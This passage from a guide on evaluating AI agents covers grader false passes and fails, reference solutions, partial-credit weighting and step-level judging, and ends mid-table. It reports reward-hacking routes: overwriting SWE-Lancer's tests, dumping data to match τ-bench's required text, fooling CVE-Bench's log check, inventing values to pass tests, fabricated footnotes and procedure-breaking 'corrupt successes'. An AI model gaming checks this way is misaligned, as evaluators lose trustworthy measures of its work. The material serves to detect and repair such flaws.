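Even a sound criterion needs a grader to apply it, and graders make two kinds of mistake. A *false fail* is a run that met the criterion but got a fail. A *false pass* is a run that fell short but got a pass. Evaluators can look for both before they rely on any scores, starting with the cheapest checks:

| Check | What it reveals | Example from the refund task |
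|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution | false fails, impossible tasks, broken environments | a correct $40 refund must pass |
| Run an agent that does nothing | credit for no work | an agent that stops at once must fail |
| Submit deliberately wrong outputs | false passes, including ways to trick the grader | a $65 refund must fail |
| Read a sample of passes and failures | mistakes that nobody thought to look for | a good run failed over a harmless note on the account |
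| Compare the grader with human graders | how often it makes each mistake | people judge whether "go on then" was a "yes" |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers tasks, which an agent should be able to solve if and only if it has the ability under test. The second covers graders, which should pass an agent if and only if it solved the task. The third covers how developers report results. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

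### Correct solutions and empty ones

Evaluators should run a reference solution through the same environment and grader as an agent's work, and rerun it whenever the environment or grader changes. For example, some tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, rely on live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

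The reference solution should also include borderline cases. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that randomness made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After the company fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because it made both changes before the score was reported again, the rise doesn't show how much the grading errors alone had lowered the score. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. A reference solution that scored exactly the target would have exposed the mismatch.

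A reference solution can itself be wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a τ-bench retail task whose expected answer exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the expected answer gives the customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy requires changing or cancelling the booking first. Replaying either answer would produce a pass, because the grader would compare it with itself, so someone has to check the answer against the policy.

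An even easier test is to run an agent that does nothing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on τ-bench, such an agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o had scored on the airline tasks. It passed tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

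The refund task would have this flaw if the kettle were still in transit. The agent should look up the order, refuse the refund and explain why, but a grader that checked only the shop's records would also pass an agent that never replied. It's better to have the grader check for the explanation too than to delete such tasks, because a test with no forbidden requests rewards agents that agree to everything.

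### Deliberately wrong outputs

An evaluator can plant errors by taking a correct run and breaking one condition at a time: refunding $65, sending the money to a new gift card, refunding before the "yes", or canceling the lamp too. Each version should fail the check written for the condition it breaks. If the $65 refund fails only because the final message is wrong, the check on the amount may not work.

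Other wrong outputs should be designed to exploit how the grader checks answers. τ-bench searches the agent's messages for required text, so Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that printed all the data it could get. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The agent needed the password to read the tests, but not to list or overwrite them. An agent that replaced every test with one that always passes could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

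An agent can also pass with a wrong output if the grader checks too little. One attack in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites, makes a database pause and measures the delay. The grader only checked that the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command in a query where it never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

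In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares each program's output with the correct output on random data. The original tests varied the numbers in that data but not its shape or its layout in memory. Researchers had a language model propose harder test cases, checked these by hand and reran existing solutions on them. They found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

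The best planted errors for testing a model that judges answers are plausible ones. One question in the web benchmark WebArena is how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. One agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the judge accepted the answer.

### Reading passes and failures

Planting errors reveals only the problems that someone has thought of. In Section 1's example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The reference solution couldn't have exposed this possible false fail, because the agent solved the problem another way, so a person had to read the run to find it.

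If the evaluator decides to accept a loophole, it needs to regrade every agent's runs under the new rule, because a developer that rereads only its own model's failures will raise only that model's score.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) read runs on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then used a language model to search 2,184 of the logs, from four benchmarks, for behaviour that the scores didn't show. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to Hardy and colleagues.

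Some agents took shortcuts. In eight runs on a web research benchmark, the agent came across the answer in a published dataset or paper, although not every agent used it. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote invented but plausible values into their code to pass the tests. Obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, appeared in 40% to 56% of the failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Not all of those runs were false fails, since on one benchmark 28% of the runs that got at least part of the task right had also met an obstacle.

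The most serious problem discovered was in a harness in τ-bench's official code. The harness shows the model some example conversations, and some of these came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness, and had to exclude them all. Even if the grader had judged every final database correctly, the scores would have been meaningless.

People checked 116 of the runs that the language model had flagged and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They didn't check the unflagged runs in the same way, so nobody knows how many problems the model missed.

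Reading a small sample by hand has a similar limitation. If an evaluator reads 50 randomly chosen passes and finds no false ones, up to about 6% of all passes could still be false, at the 95% confidence level. If the evaluator reads 300 and finds none, the upper bound is about 1%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and agents' attempts. Investigator agents then examined those tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

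Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, which causes correct work to fail. Others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete work. The engineers named this second problem as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%, so the automated review may be worse at spotting false passes. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that those models passed.

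### Agreement with human graders

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR compared the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgments of maintainers, who decide what goes into real software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 reported issues, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

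The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Part of the gap therefore comes from the maintainers applying a stricter criterion than the tests. The maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on just one.

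METR acknowledges that the study has limits. The agents got a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

Agreement matters most when the grader is a language model. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model that judged conversations with customer-facing agents in real use. The judge caught only about one in five of the types of defect that people had identified. If such a judge finds no defects, that gives almost no reassurance, because there could still be defects of the types it misses.

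### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the agent's true success rate. Let f be the false-fail rate, which is the chance that the grader fails a successful run, and g the false-pass rate, the chance that it passes an unsuccessful one. A share p of the runs succeed, and the grader passes 1 − f of them. The other 1 − p fail, and the grader passes g of those. Adding the two groups gives:

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

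Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a judge that wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones:

| True success rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

A grader that fails 10% of successful runs (f = 0.1) and passes 30% of failed ones (g = 0.3) overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is g / (f + g), here 75%. The grader also shrinks every difference between agents by the factor 1 − f − g, so a true gap of 40 points appears as 24. The ranking is reliable only if f and g are the same for each agent. If a judge is more easily fooled by one model's confident style, g is higher for that model, and the judge could rank it above a better one.

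If f and g are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

An observed 60% then becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

To estimate f and g, people have to grade a sample of the same runs. The false-fail rate f is measured on the runs that people pass, and the false-pass rate g on the runs they fail. g differs from the share of passes that are false, which also depends on the agent's true success rate. Over 100 runs, the judge in the table would give an agent with a true rate of 90% about 84 passes, of which 3 are false. It would give an agent with a true rate of 10% about 36 passes, of which 27 are false.

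The number of human-graded examples also limits the correction's precision. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with this judge and an observed rate of 30%, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of 10 points takes about 200 human-graded examples, even with unlimited test runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. If f and g are both 45%, the formula divides by 0.10, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

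### Errors over repeated runs

A grader that is wrong 2% of the time is often accurate enough for a completion rate, but it can distort scores that combine many runs. Two such scores are pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Suppose the grader has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each run. An agent that always succeeds then gets 20 passes in a row with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and an agent that always fails gets at least one pass in 20 runs with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

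The result is very different if the mistakes always affect the same 2% of tasks:

| Agent and score | One run | 20 runs, independent errors | 20 runs, errors on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent, pass^k | 98% | 67% | 98% |
| Useless agent, pass@k | 2% | 33% | 2% |

A model that judges a borderline reply differently each time makes nearly independent errors, while a wrong answer key produces the same error in every run. Errors repeated in this way for the agent that did nothing on τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues report that it scored 38% on the airline tasks for both pass@k and pass^k, whatever the value of k.

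Grading the same trajectory several times helps to distinguish random grading errors from recurring ones. If the verdict changes, at least some of the error is random, and a majority vote can reduce it. With three independent gradings, an error rate of 2% falls to about 0.1%. Neither voting nor adding runs fixes a wrong answer key. More runs can even make the resulting error more convincing, because an agent that is marked as failing a task 20 times out of 20 appears to lack the ability.

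Many errors fall between these extremes because they depend on what the agent does. For example, a check of the shop's records will pass every refund issued before the customer says "yes". A careful agent may never issue a refund early, while a hasty one might do so in half its runs. The grader's false-pass rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the grader, and an evaluator needs to measure it again for each new agent.

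### Repairing the benchmarks

Recurring errors go away only when someone repairs the task or the grader. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The highest completion rate on all 50 is 58.8%. The companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists a highest rate of 83.1% on the remaining 26. The faulty tasks may also have been harder, so grading errors may not explain the whole difference. Princeton now uses the smaller set for its main results.

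Cuadron and colleagues instead corrected the tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified. The maintainers of Yao and colleagues' τ-bench have since released a new version, τ³-bench, with corrections from Amazon's audits and from Anthropic. More than 75 fixes remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and correct impossible requirements. The announcement doesn't mention credit for doing nothing, so it's still worth running an agent that does nothing on the current version.

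Zhu and colleagues helped repair CVE-Bench's check for the pause command and closed a shortcut that had let agents pass another task from inside the test network. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written specifically for testing models. Older scores stay in circulation after a repair or withdrawal, but a τ-bench result from 2024 isn't comparable with one on the corrected tasks, even for the same agent.

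## Subgoals and partial credit

Even a grader that makes no mistakes gives the same zero to very different failures. In the refund task, an agent that gives up after finding the customer's account scores the same as one that does everything correctly until the refund tool breaks. Evaluators can distinguish these failures by splitting the task into *subgoals*, intermediate results they can check separately, and giving a failed run *partial credit* for the ones it achieved.

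### Splitting a task into subgoals

The refund task divides into five subgoals:

- customer identified: the agent found the right account;
- eligibility checked: it read the order and the return policy;
- confirmation obtained: the customer said "yes" before any refund;
- refund issued: $40 for the kettle went to a permitted destination;
- customer told: the agent correctly reported what had happened.

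Subgoals work best when they describe results instead of actions. If "customer identified" required a search by email address, an agent that found the same account from an order number would unfairly lose credit. Alternative acceptable results belong in one subgoal, joined by "or". If each of the refund's two permitted destinations were a separate subgoal, no run could earn full credit.

Some subgoals have to happen in a certain order. ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, called the key events that must happen *milestones*. It arranged them in a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows show which events must come before others and never form a loop. For the refund task, arrows would lead from reading the order and reading the policy to the customer's "yes", then to the refund and the final report. No arrow would connect the order and the policy, because the agent can read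 them in either order. ToolSandbox also had *minefields*, events that must not happen.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) also uses milestones, but without the graph. Each subgoal is a short note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model reads the log and decides whether the agent achieved it. A note can cover a tool call, the order of several calls or something the agent should say. The model judges each subgoal several times, and the majority verdict counts. A run's progress is the share of its subgoals that the agent achieved.

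Such notes are quick to write, and the judge doesn't need access to the shop's database. But without that access, it may credit a refund that never arrived if the refund tool wrongly reported success. A program that inspects the final database would catch this error but couldn't tell whether the agent had read the policy, so the refund task needs both kinds of evidence.

When a subgoal is checked can matter too. Chong and colleagues track progress during a conversation and assume that an agent can't undo a subgoal it has achieved. This is true of reading a policy, but a programming agent can easily break a feature that worked an hour earlier, so subgoals of that kind need checking again at the end of the run.

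Even a careful list of subgoals can penalise a route that its author didn't foresee. Suppose the shop adds a returns tool that checks the policy automatically. An agent that relies on the tool never opens the policy, so it loses the mark for "eligibility checked" even though it handles the refund correctly. An evaluator can avoid this by giving full marks to any run that meets the overall success criterion and using subgoals only to score failed runs. But an agent that takes the new route and fails later would still get too little credit.

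### Choosing the weights

The usual formula for combining subgoals is a weighted average:

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the run's score on subgoal k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is that subgoal's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1.

Suppose the refund tool fails and the agent tells the customer so. The run misses only the refund subgoal. With equal weights, it scores 4/5 = 0.8. If the refund has weight 4 and the other four subgoals have weight 1 each, it scores 4/8 = 0.5.

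The weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent C always does everything except issue the refund. Agent D completes the whole task in half its runs, and in the other half gives up after finding the account. With equal weights, C leads by 0.8 to 0.6. If the refund has weight 3, they tie, and if it has weight 4, D leads by 0.56 to 0.50. C never refunds a customer, so a shop would have little reason to use equal weights here.

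With equal weights, the score also depends on how finely the author divides the work. If the author splits finding the account into two subgoals and checking eligibility into three, the task has eight subgoals instead of five. An agent that stops after checking eligibility then scores 5/8 (0.63) rather than 2/5 (0.40). Preliminary work is often easy to break into small checks, so it can gain weight without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, an author can fix the weight of each stage first and then divide it among that stage's checks.

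Different reasonable ways of setting the weights can give different results. Issuing the refund takes a single tool call, so it would count for little if the weights were based on effort, but would count the most if they were based on value to the customer. Calculating the ranking under a few reasonable sets of weights shows whether it depends on the choice.

### Forbidden events and thresholds

But putting more weight on the refund also reduces the penalty for breaking the rule about confirmation. An agent that issues the correct refund without asking the customer scores 0.8 with equal weights, but 0.88 when the refund has weight 4.

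Forbidden events, the equivalent of ToolSandbox's minefields, can fix this. One simple way is to set R to 0 if a forbidden event occurred, as in the gate-and-score pattern. In the last column of this table, the forbidden events are a refund without prior confirmation and a refund of the wrong amount:

| Run | Equal weights | Refund has weight 4 | Weight 4, with forbidden events |
|---|---|---|---|
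| The agent does everything properly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The refund tool fails, and the agent says so | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The refund tool fails, but the agent reports success | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| It refunds $40 without asking | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0 |
| It agrees on $40, refunds $65 and reports $65 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It finds the account and stops | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Without a list of forbidden events, the agent that overpays the customer by $25 gets the same score as the one that honestly reports a broken tool. A shop might also want to forbid falsely reporting success, since the customer would wait for money that isn't coming. But if the list includes trivial faults, such as a harmless note on the account, partial credit becomes almost as strict as an all-conditions verdict.

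Evaluators often turn R back into a pass or a fail by counting a run as a success if R ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold they choose. With τ = 1, the agent has to achieve every subgoal. The effect of a lower threshold depends on how many subgoals there are. A threshold of 0.95 still requires all of them if a task has five equal subgoals, but if it has 20, the agent can miss any one and pass, even if that one is the refund. To make a subgoal essential, the task's author has to give it more than a share 1 − τ of the total weight, or require it separately.

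### What partial credit reveals on hard tasks

Partial credit is most informative when almost every run fails. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with a 90-minute limit for each. In one, the agent acts as a lawyer on four legal matters, with 70 stages and about 600 documents. In another, it plays chess against a program far stronger than any human, and its score depends on how long it survives. An evaluator would learn almost nothing from the chess task by recording only whether the agent won.

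The benchmark uses the weighted formula above. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where needed. After each run, a program examines the files, test results and other evidence the agent left. Some subgoals are yes/no checks, such as whether a service responds. Others allow partial credit. For example, a reproduced measurement gets full credit if it is close enough to the original, and the credit falls steadily to zero as the error grows. In games and other repeated tasks, a subgoal's score can be the share of levels passed or attempts that succeeded.

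Li and colleagues also guarded against easy credit. In tasks where the agent must repair a faulty program, it can see a few simple checks that carry little weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as missing values or rotated images. The reference solution has to score exactly 1 on all of them.

The researchers ran 17 models once on each task, which gave 782 runs:

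| Score R | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| from 0.05 up to 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Ten of the 17 models didn't complete a single task perfectly, so a strict completion rate would tie them for last place. Grok 4.5 did best, with a mean score of 0.51 and 13 tasks at 0.95 or above, nine of them perfect. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 scored 0.95 or above on any task, but their mean scores were 0.25 and 0.10. Five of Kimi K2.6's runs scored between 0.75 and 0.94.

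The rank correlation between the models' pass rates (at a threshold of 0.95) and their mean scores was 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. Models that finish more tasks usually get further on average, but there are exceptions. Some of the agreement is automatic, because every pass also raises the mean score. With only one run per task, small differences may be due to chance. For example, the models that passed exactly one task had mean scores from 0.27 to 0.32, which is weak evidence for ranking one above another.

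The pass rate depends heavily on the threshold. If the researchers had required a perfect score, only 3.2% of the runs would have passed instead of 6.4%. With a threshold of 0.85, another 68 runs would have passed, for a total of 15.1%. A pass rate reported for this benchmark without its threshold could be any of these figures. The difficulty was also partly a design choice, since the researchers kept adjusting the tasks until they were challenging for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, within the time limit.

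The paper gives a cause for 660 unsuccessful runs, and in 518 of them (79%) the agent was still working when its time ran out. The scores show that most of these agents were far from finished, with a mean between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. R therefore partly measures speed. An agent that works slowly but correctly gets a low score, and might do much better with a longer limit. The limit may not have been the same for every model, as Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task.

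In another 124 runs, the agent stopped by itself before time ran out. Fourteen of these runs scored at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues call them "false finishes" because the agent apparently thought the work was complete. Seven models stopped on the legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. The researchers blame poor self-checking. But when so many models stop at nearly the same point, the cause could also be an unclear instruction or a faulty check, and someone would have to read the runs to find out. Pass/fail scoring would have given these runs the same result as runs that made little progress, so nobody would have had a reason to read them.

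### High grades for unusable work

A high score can also make unfinished work look more useful than it is. Epoch AI's tests on its own work are a good example because the graders would have had to use the results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

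The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric points on average, but this does not mean that they completed about two-thirds of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

None of the six models that Hong tested in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees either, not even the two that lead the group's general index of AI capabilities.

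The gap between grades and usable work exists partly because some points on a rubric are much easier to earn than others. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could fairly earn rubric credit for running the experiment and analysing the data, even though its main conclusion came from a mistake in the set-up.

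A test will tend to understate what models can do if its designers drop tasks once models can do them. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work.

There is a similar gap on AA-Briefcase, which gives agents long office projects whose information is scattered over thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the rubric's criteria, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The gap is partly arithmetic, since an agent that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time has an average score of 90% but meets all 20 on only 12% of tasks. An agent that met every criterion on nine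 tasks in ten and none on the tenth would have the same average. The average can't distinguish these two agents, but a chart of all the scores, like the table of 782 runs above, would.

The value of unfinished work depends on what it would take to finish it. If the refund tool fails at the last step, a staff member who takes over already has the right account, a confirmed return and the customer's agreement, and only needs to send the money. Partial credit for that run reflects the work the staff member doesn't have to repeat.

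Partial credit can overstate the value of work that contains many small errors. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The result was readable, but it still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to rewrite it from scratch. In another trial, the agent ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article into a publishing website, then made up the footnotes. A grader that measured how much of the text was copied would have given it a high score.

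Evaluators could measure this directly by timing people as they finish or repair the agent's work:

credit = 1 − (time to check and finish the agent's work) / (time to do the task from scratch)

Any negative result would count as 0. If a refund normally takes a staff member five minutes and finishing the agent's attempt takes one, the credit is 0.8. The newsletter article would get 0, because repairing it seemed like more work than starting again. Timing people costs far more than running a program, so this method suits a sample of runs better than a whole benchmark. It could then show whether the weights in R give credit for work that people can use.

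## Judging individual steps and combining their scores

Subgoals show how far a run got, but agents can reach the same subgoal in very different ways. One agent might find the customer's account with a single search, while another opens five other customers' accounts first. If both then handle the refund correctly, both get full marks. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to judge the individual steps.

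### When the route matters

Some rules govern how an agent works, and breaking them may not show in the result. In τ²-bench, for example, an agent must not write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted 449 violations of this rule by Claude models in runs with a perfect score. Many may be harmless, such as sending "Let me check your order" together with the lookup. But an agent also breaks the rule if it asks the customer a question and issues a refund in the same message, before the customer can answer.

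*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that gets full marks despite breaking procedure. A language model flagged 32 such runs by GPT-5 on airline tasks, and the researchers confirmed 30 of them. In some of them, the agent offered compensation without authority or misstated the cancellation rules. The researchers reviewed only flagged runs, so there may have been more.

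Judging steps also helps to diagnose failures. A shop that knows only that 30% of refunds fail can't tell whether to repair the search tool or rewrite the agent's instructions. Many failed runs, though, have no single step that ruined them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such a step in 596 failed τ-bench runs. After each change an agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of the failures (11%) contained a change that made this impossible, such as sending the $40 to a stranger would be. In most failures, the agent stopped too early, when it could still have reached the goal.

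For failures without a decisive step, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. As a result, always choosing the last step, without reading the run, is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, this rule does little better than chance. An accuracy of 80% at locating failures therefore means little unless it is higher than the rule's accuracy.

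### Comparing a run with a reference

One way to score the steps is to compare them with a *reference trajectory*, a record of a run that the evaluator considers correct. The comparison can be more or less strict:

- an *exact match* requires the same actions in the same order, with nothing added;
- an *in-order match* requires all the reference actions in the same order, but allows others in between;
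- an *any-order match* requires all the reference actions, in any order;
- *precision* is the share of the agent's actions that appear in the reference;
- *recall* is the share of the reference actions that the agent carried out.

Suppose the reference for the refund task has four tool calls: find the account, read the order, open the policy, refund. Four other runs would score as follows:

| The agent's tool calls | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall |
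|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| account, policy, order, refund | no | no | yes | 100% | 100% |
| mistyped search, account, order, policy, refund | no | yes | yes | 80% | 100% |
| account, order, automatic returns tool, refund | no | no | no | 75% | 75% |
| account, order, policy, then nothing | no | no | no | 100% | 75% |

The agent that uses the returns tool does the job correctly, because the tool checks the policy. Yet it has the same recall and lower precision than the agent that never issues the refund. The reference doesn't mark which of its actions are necessary and which are just one person's way of working.

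The result also depends on which details have to match. If only tool names count, a refund of $65 matches the reference perfectly, but if every detail counts, even a search by order number loses credit. Exact matching makes sense mainly when the task requires a specific sequence, as with a bank's fixed series of identity checks.

Using several references makes the comparison fairer. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) evaluated programming agents against at least five passing runs of each task. It merged these runs into a graph, where they share a path while their actions are equivalent and branch where their actions differ. Two search commands with the same purpose, for example, count as equivalent. A run never contributes to the reference used to score it.

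Even a merged reference covers only routes that some earlier agent took. The method also doesn't count a wasteful action as wasteful if a passing run in the reference contains it.

Merging didn't improve the prediction of success either. The researchers measured prediction by how often a passing run scored above a failing one, where 50% is chance. The full method, which also considers how orderly a run is, reached 77%. Comparing each run with every passing run separately and keeping the best match reached 81%. The merged graph is more useful for showing where a run left the known routes.

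If no reference exists, an evaluator can compare an agent's runs with one another. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran each task three more times and measured how far the runs agreed. Agreement was often a good sign of success. One exception was GPT-4o mini on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where it succeeded 11% of the time. A language model judged whether pairs of runs had reached the same outcome. Most pairs were two failures, and this measure of agreement predicted success worse than chance.

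### Having a model judge each step

A language model can also judge steps without a reference, but "Was this a good step?" is too vague a question. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress towards it, and whether the step completes it.

The benchmark contains 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A language model divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so an agent can't get credit for easy subgoals out of order. Human annotators then labelled every step of recorded runs, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, so comparing the two sets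 of labels shows how closely two people agree.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol entire runs, some with hundreds of screenshots. The table shows how closely its labels and the reviewers' labels match the annotators', measured by macro-F1 out of 100. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight.

| Question about the step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
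|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model recognises a completed subgoal almost as well as a person does, but it's much worse at judging feasibility and progress. People also agree with each other less on these. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, people could reasonably disagree about whether it made progress. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, the model marked 5.1% of cases as infeasible, compared with 9.7% with no reasoning and 15.3% for people.

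The benchmark's main score depends on completion, which is the question the judge answers well. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. Judging runs of all 305 tasks costs about $250, far less than paying people would.

The progress labels matter most for diagnosis, though. The judge labeled 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks as making progress, compared with 39% of MiniMax M3's. Judging errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and the screenshots show MiniMax M3 missing the buttons it was trying to press. A difference of a few percentage points between two strong agents would be much less convincing.

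Step labels also show wasted effort in successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but took 59 steps in a row that had nothing to do with the goal.

Finding incorrect steps is harder than recognising finished subgoals. For *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people marked 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect, and about 500 were incorrect. A judge that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time, so the paper measures how well judges find the incorrect steps. The best judge found 43% of them, and about half of the steps it flagged were correct. Wan and colleagues chose runs whose outcome was hard to determine from the screenshots, so judges may do better on ordinary runs.

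A step's score also depends on how much of the run the judge can see. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to score the steps of mathematical solutions. In one solution, the second step guesses the wrong formula for the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15. A model that reads from the beginning gave this step a perfect 1.00, apparently treating it as a guess to be tested later, while one that reads from the end gave it 0.29. Someone judging an agent may likewise need to see later steps to notice that an edit broke something.

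### Passes reached by luck

Sahoo and colleagues used their merged references to look for *lucky passes*, in which the agent reaches a correct result through a poor process. They examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A program labelled each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then gave each run a quality score out of 100, based mainly on how much of a known solution the run covered and whether it moved forward through these stages or kept returning to earlier ones. The researchers counted a pass as lucky if it scored below 47, and 122 runs (10.7%) did.

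| Type of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one passed |
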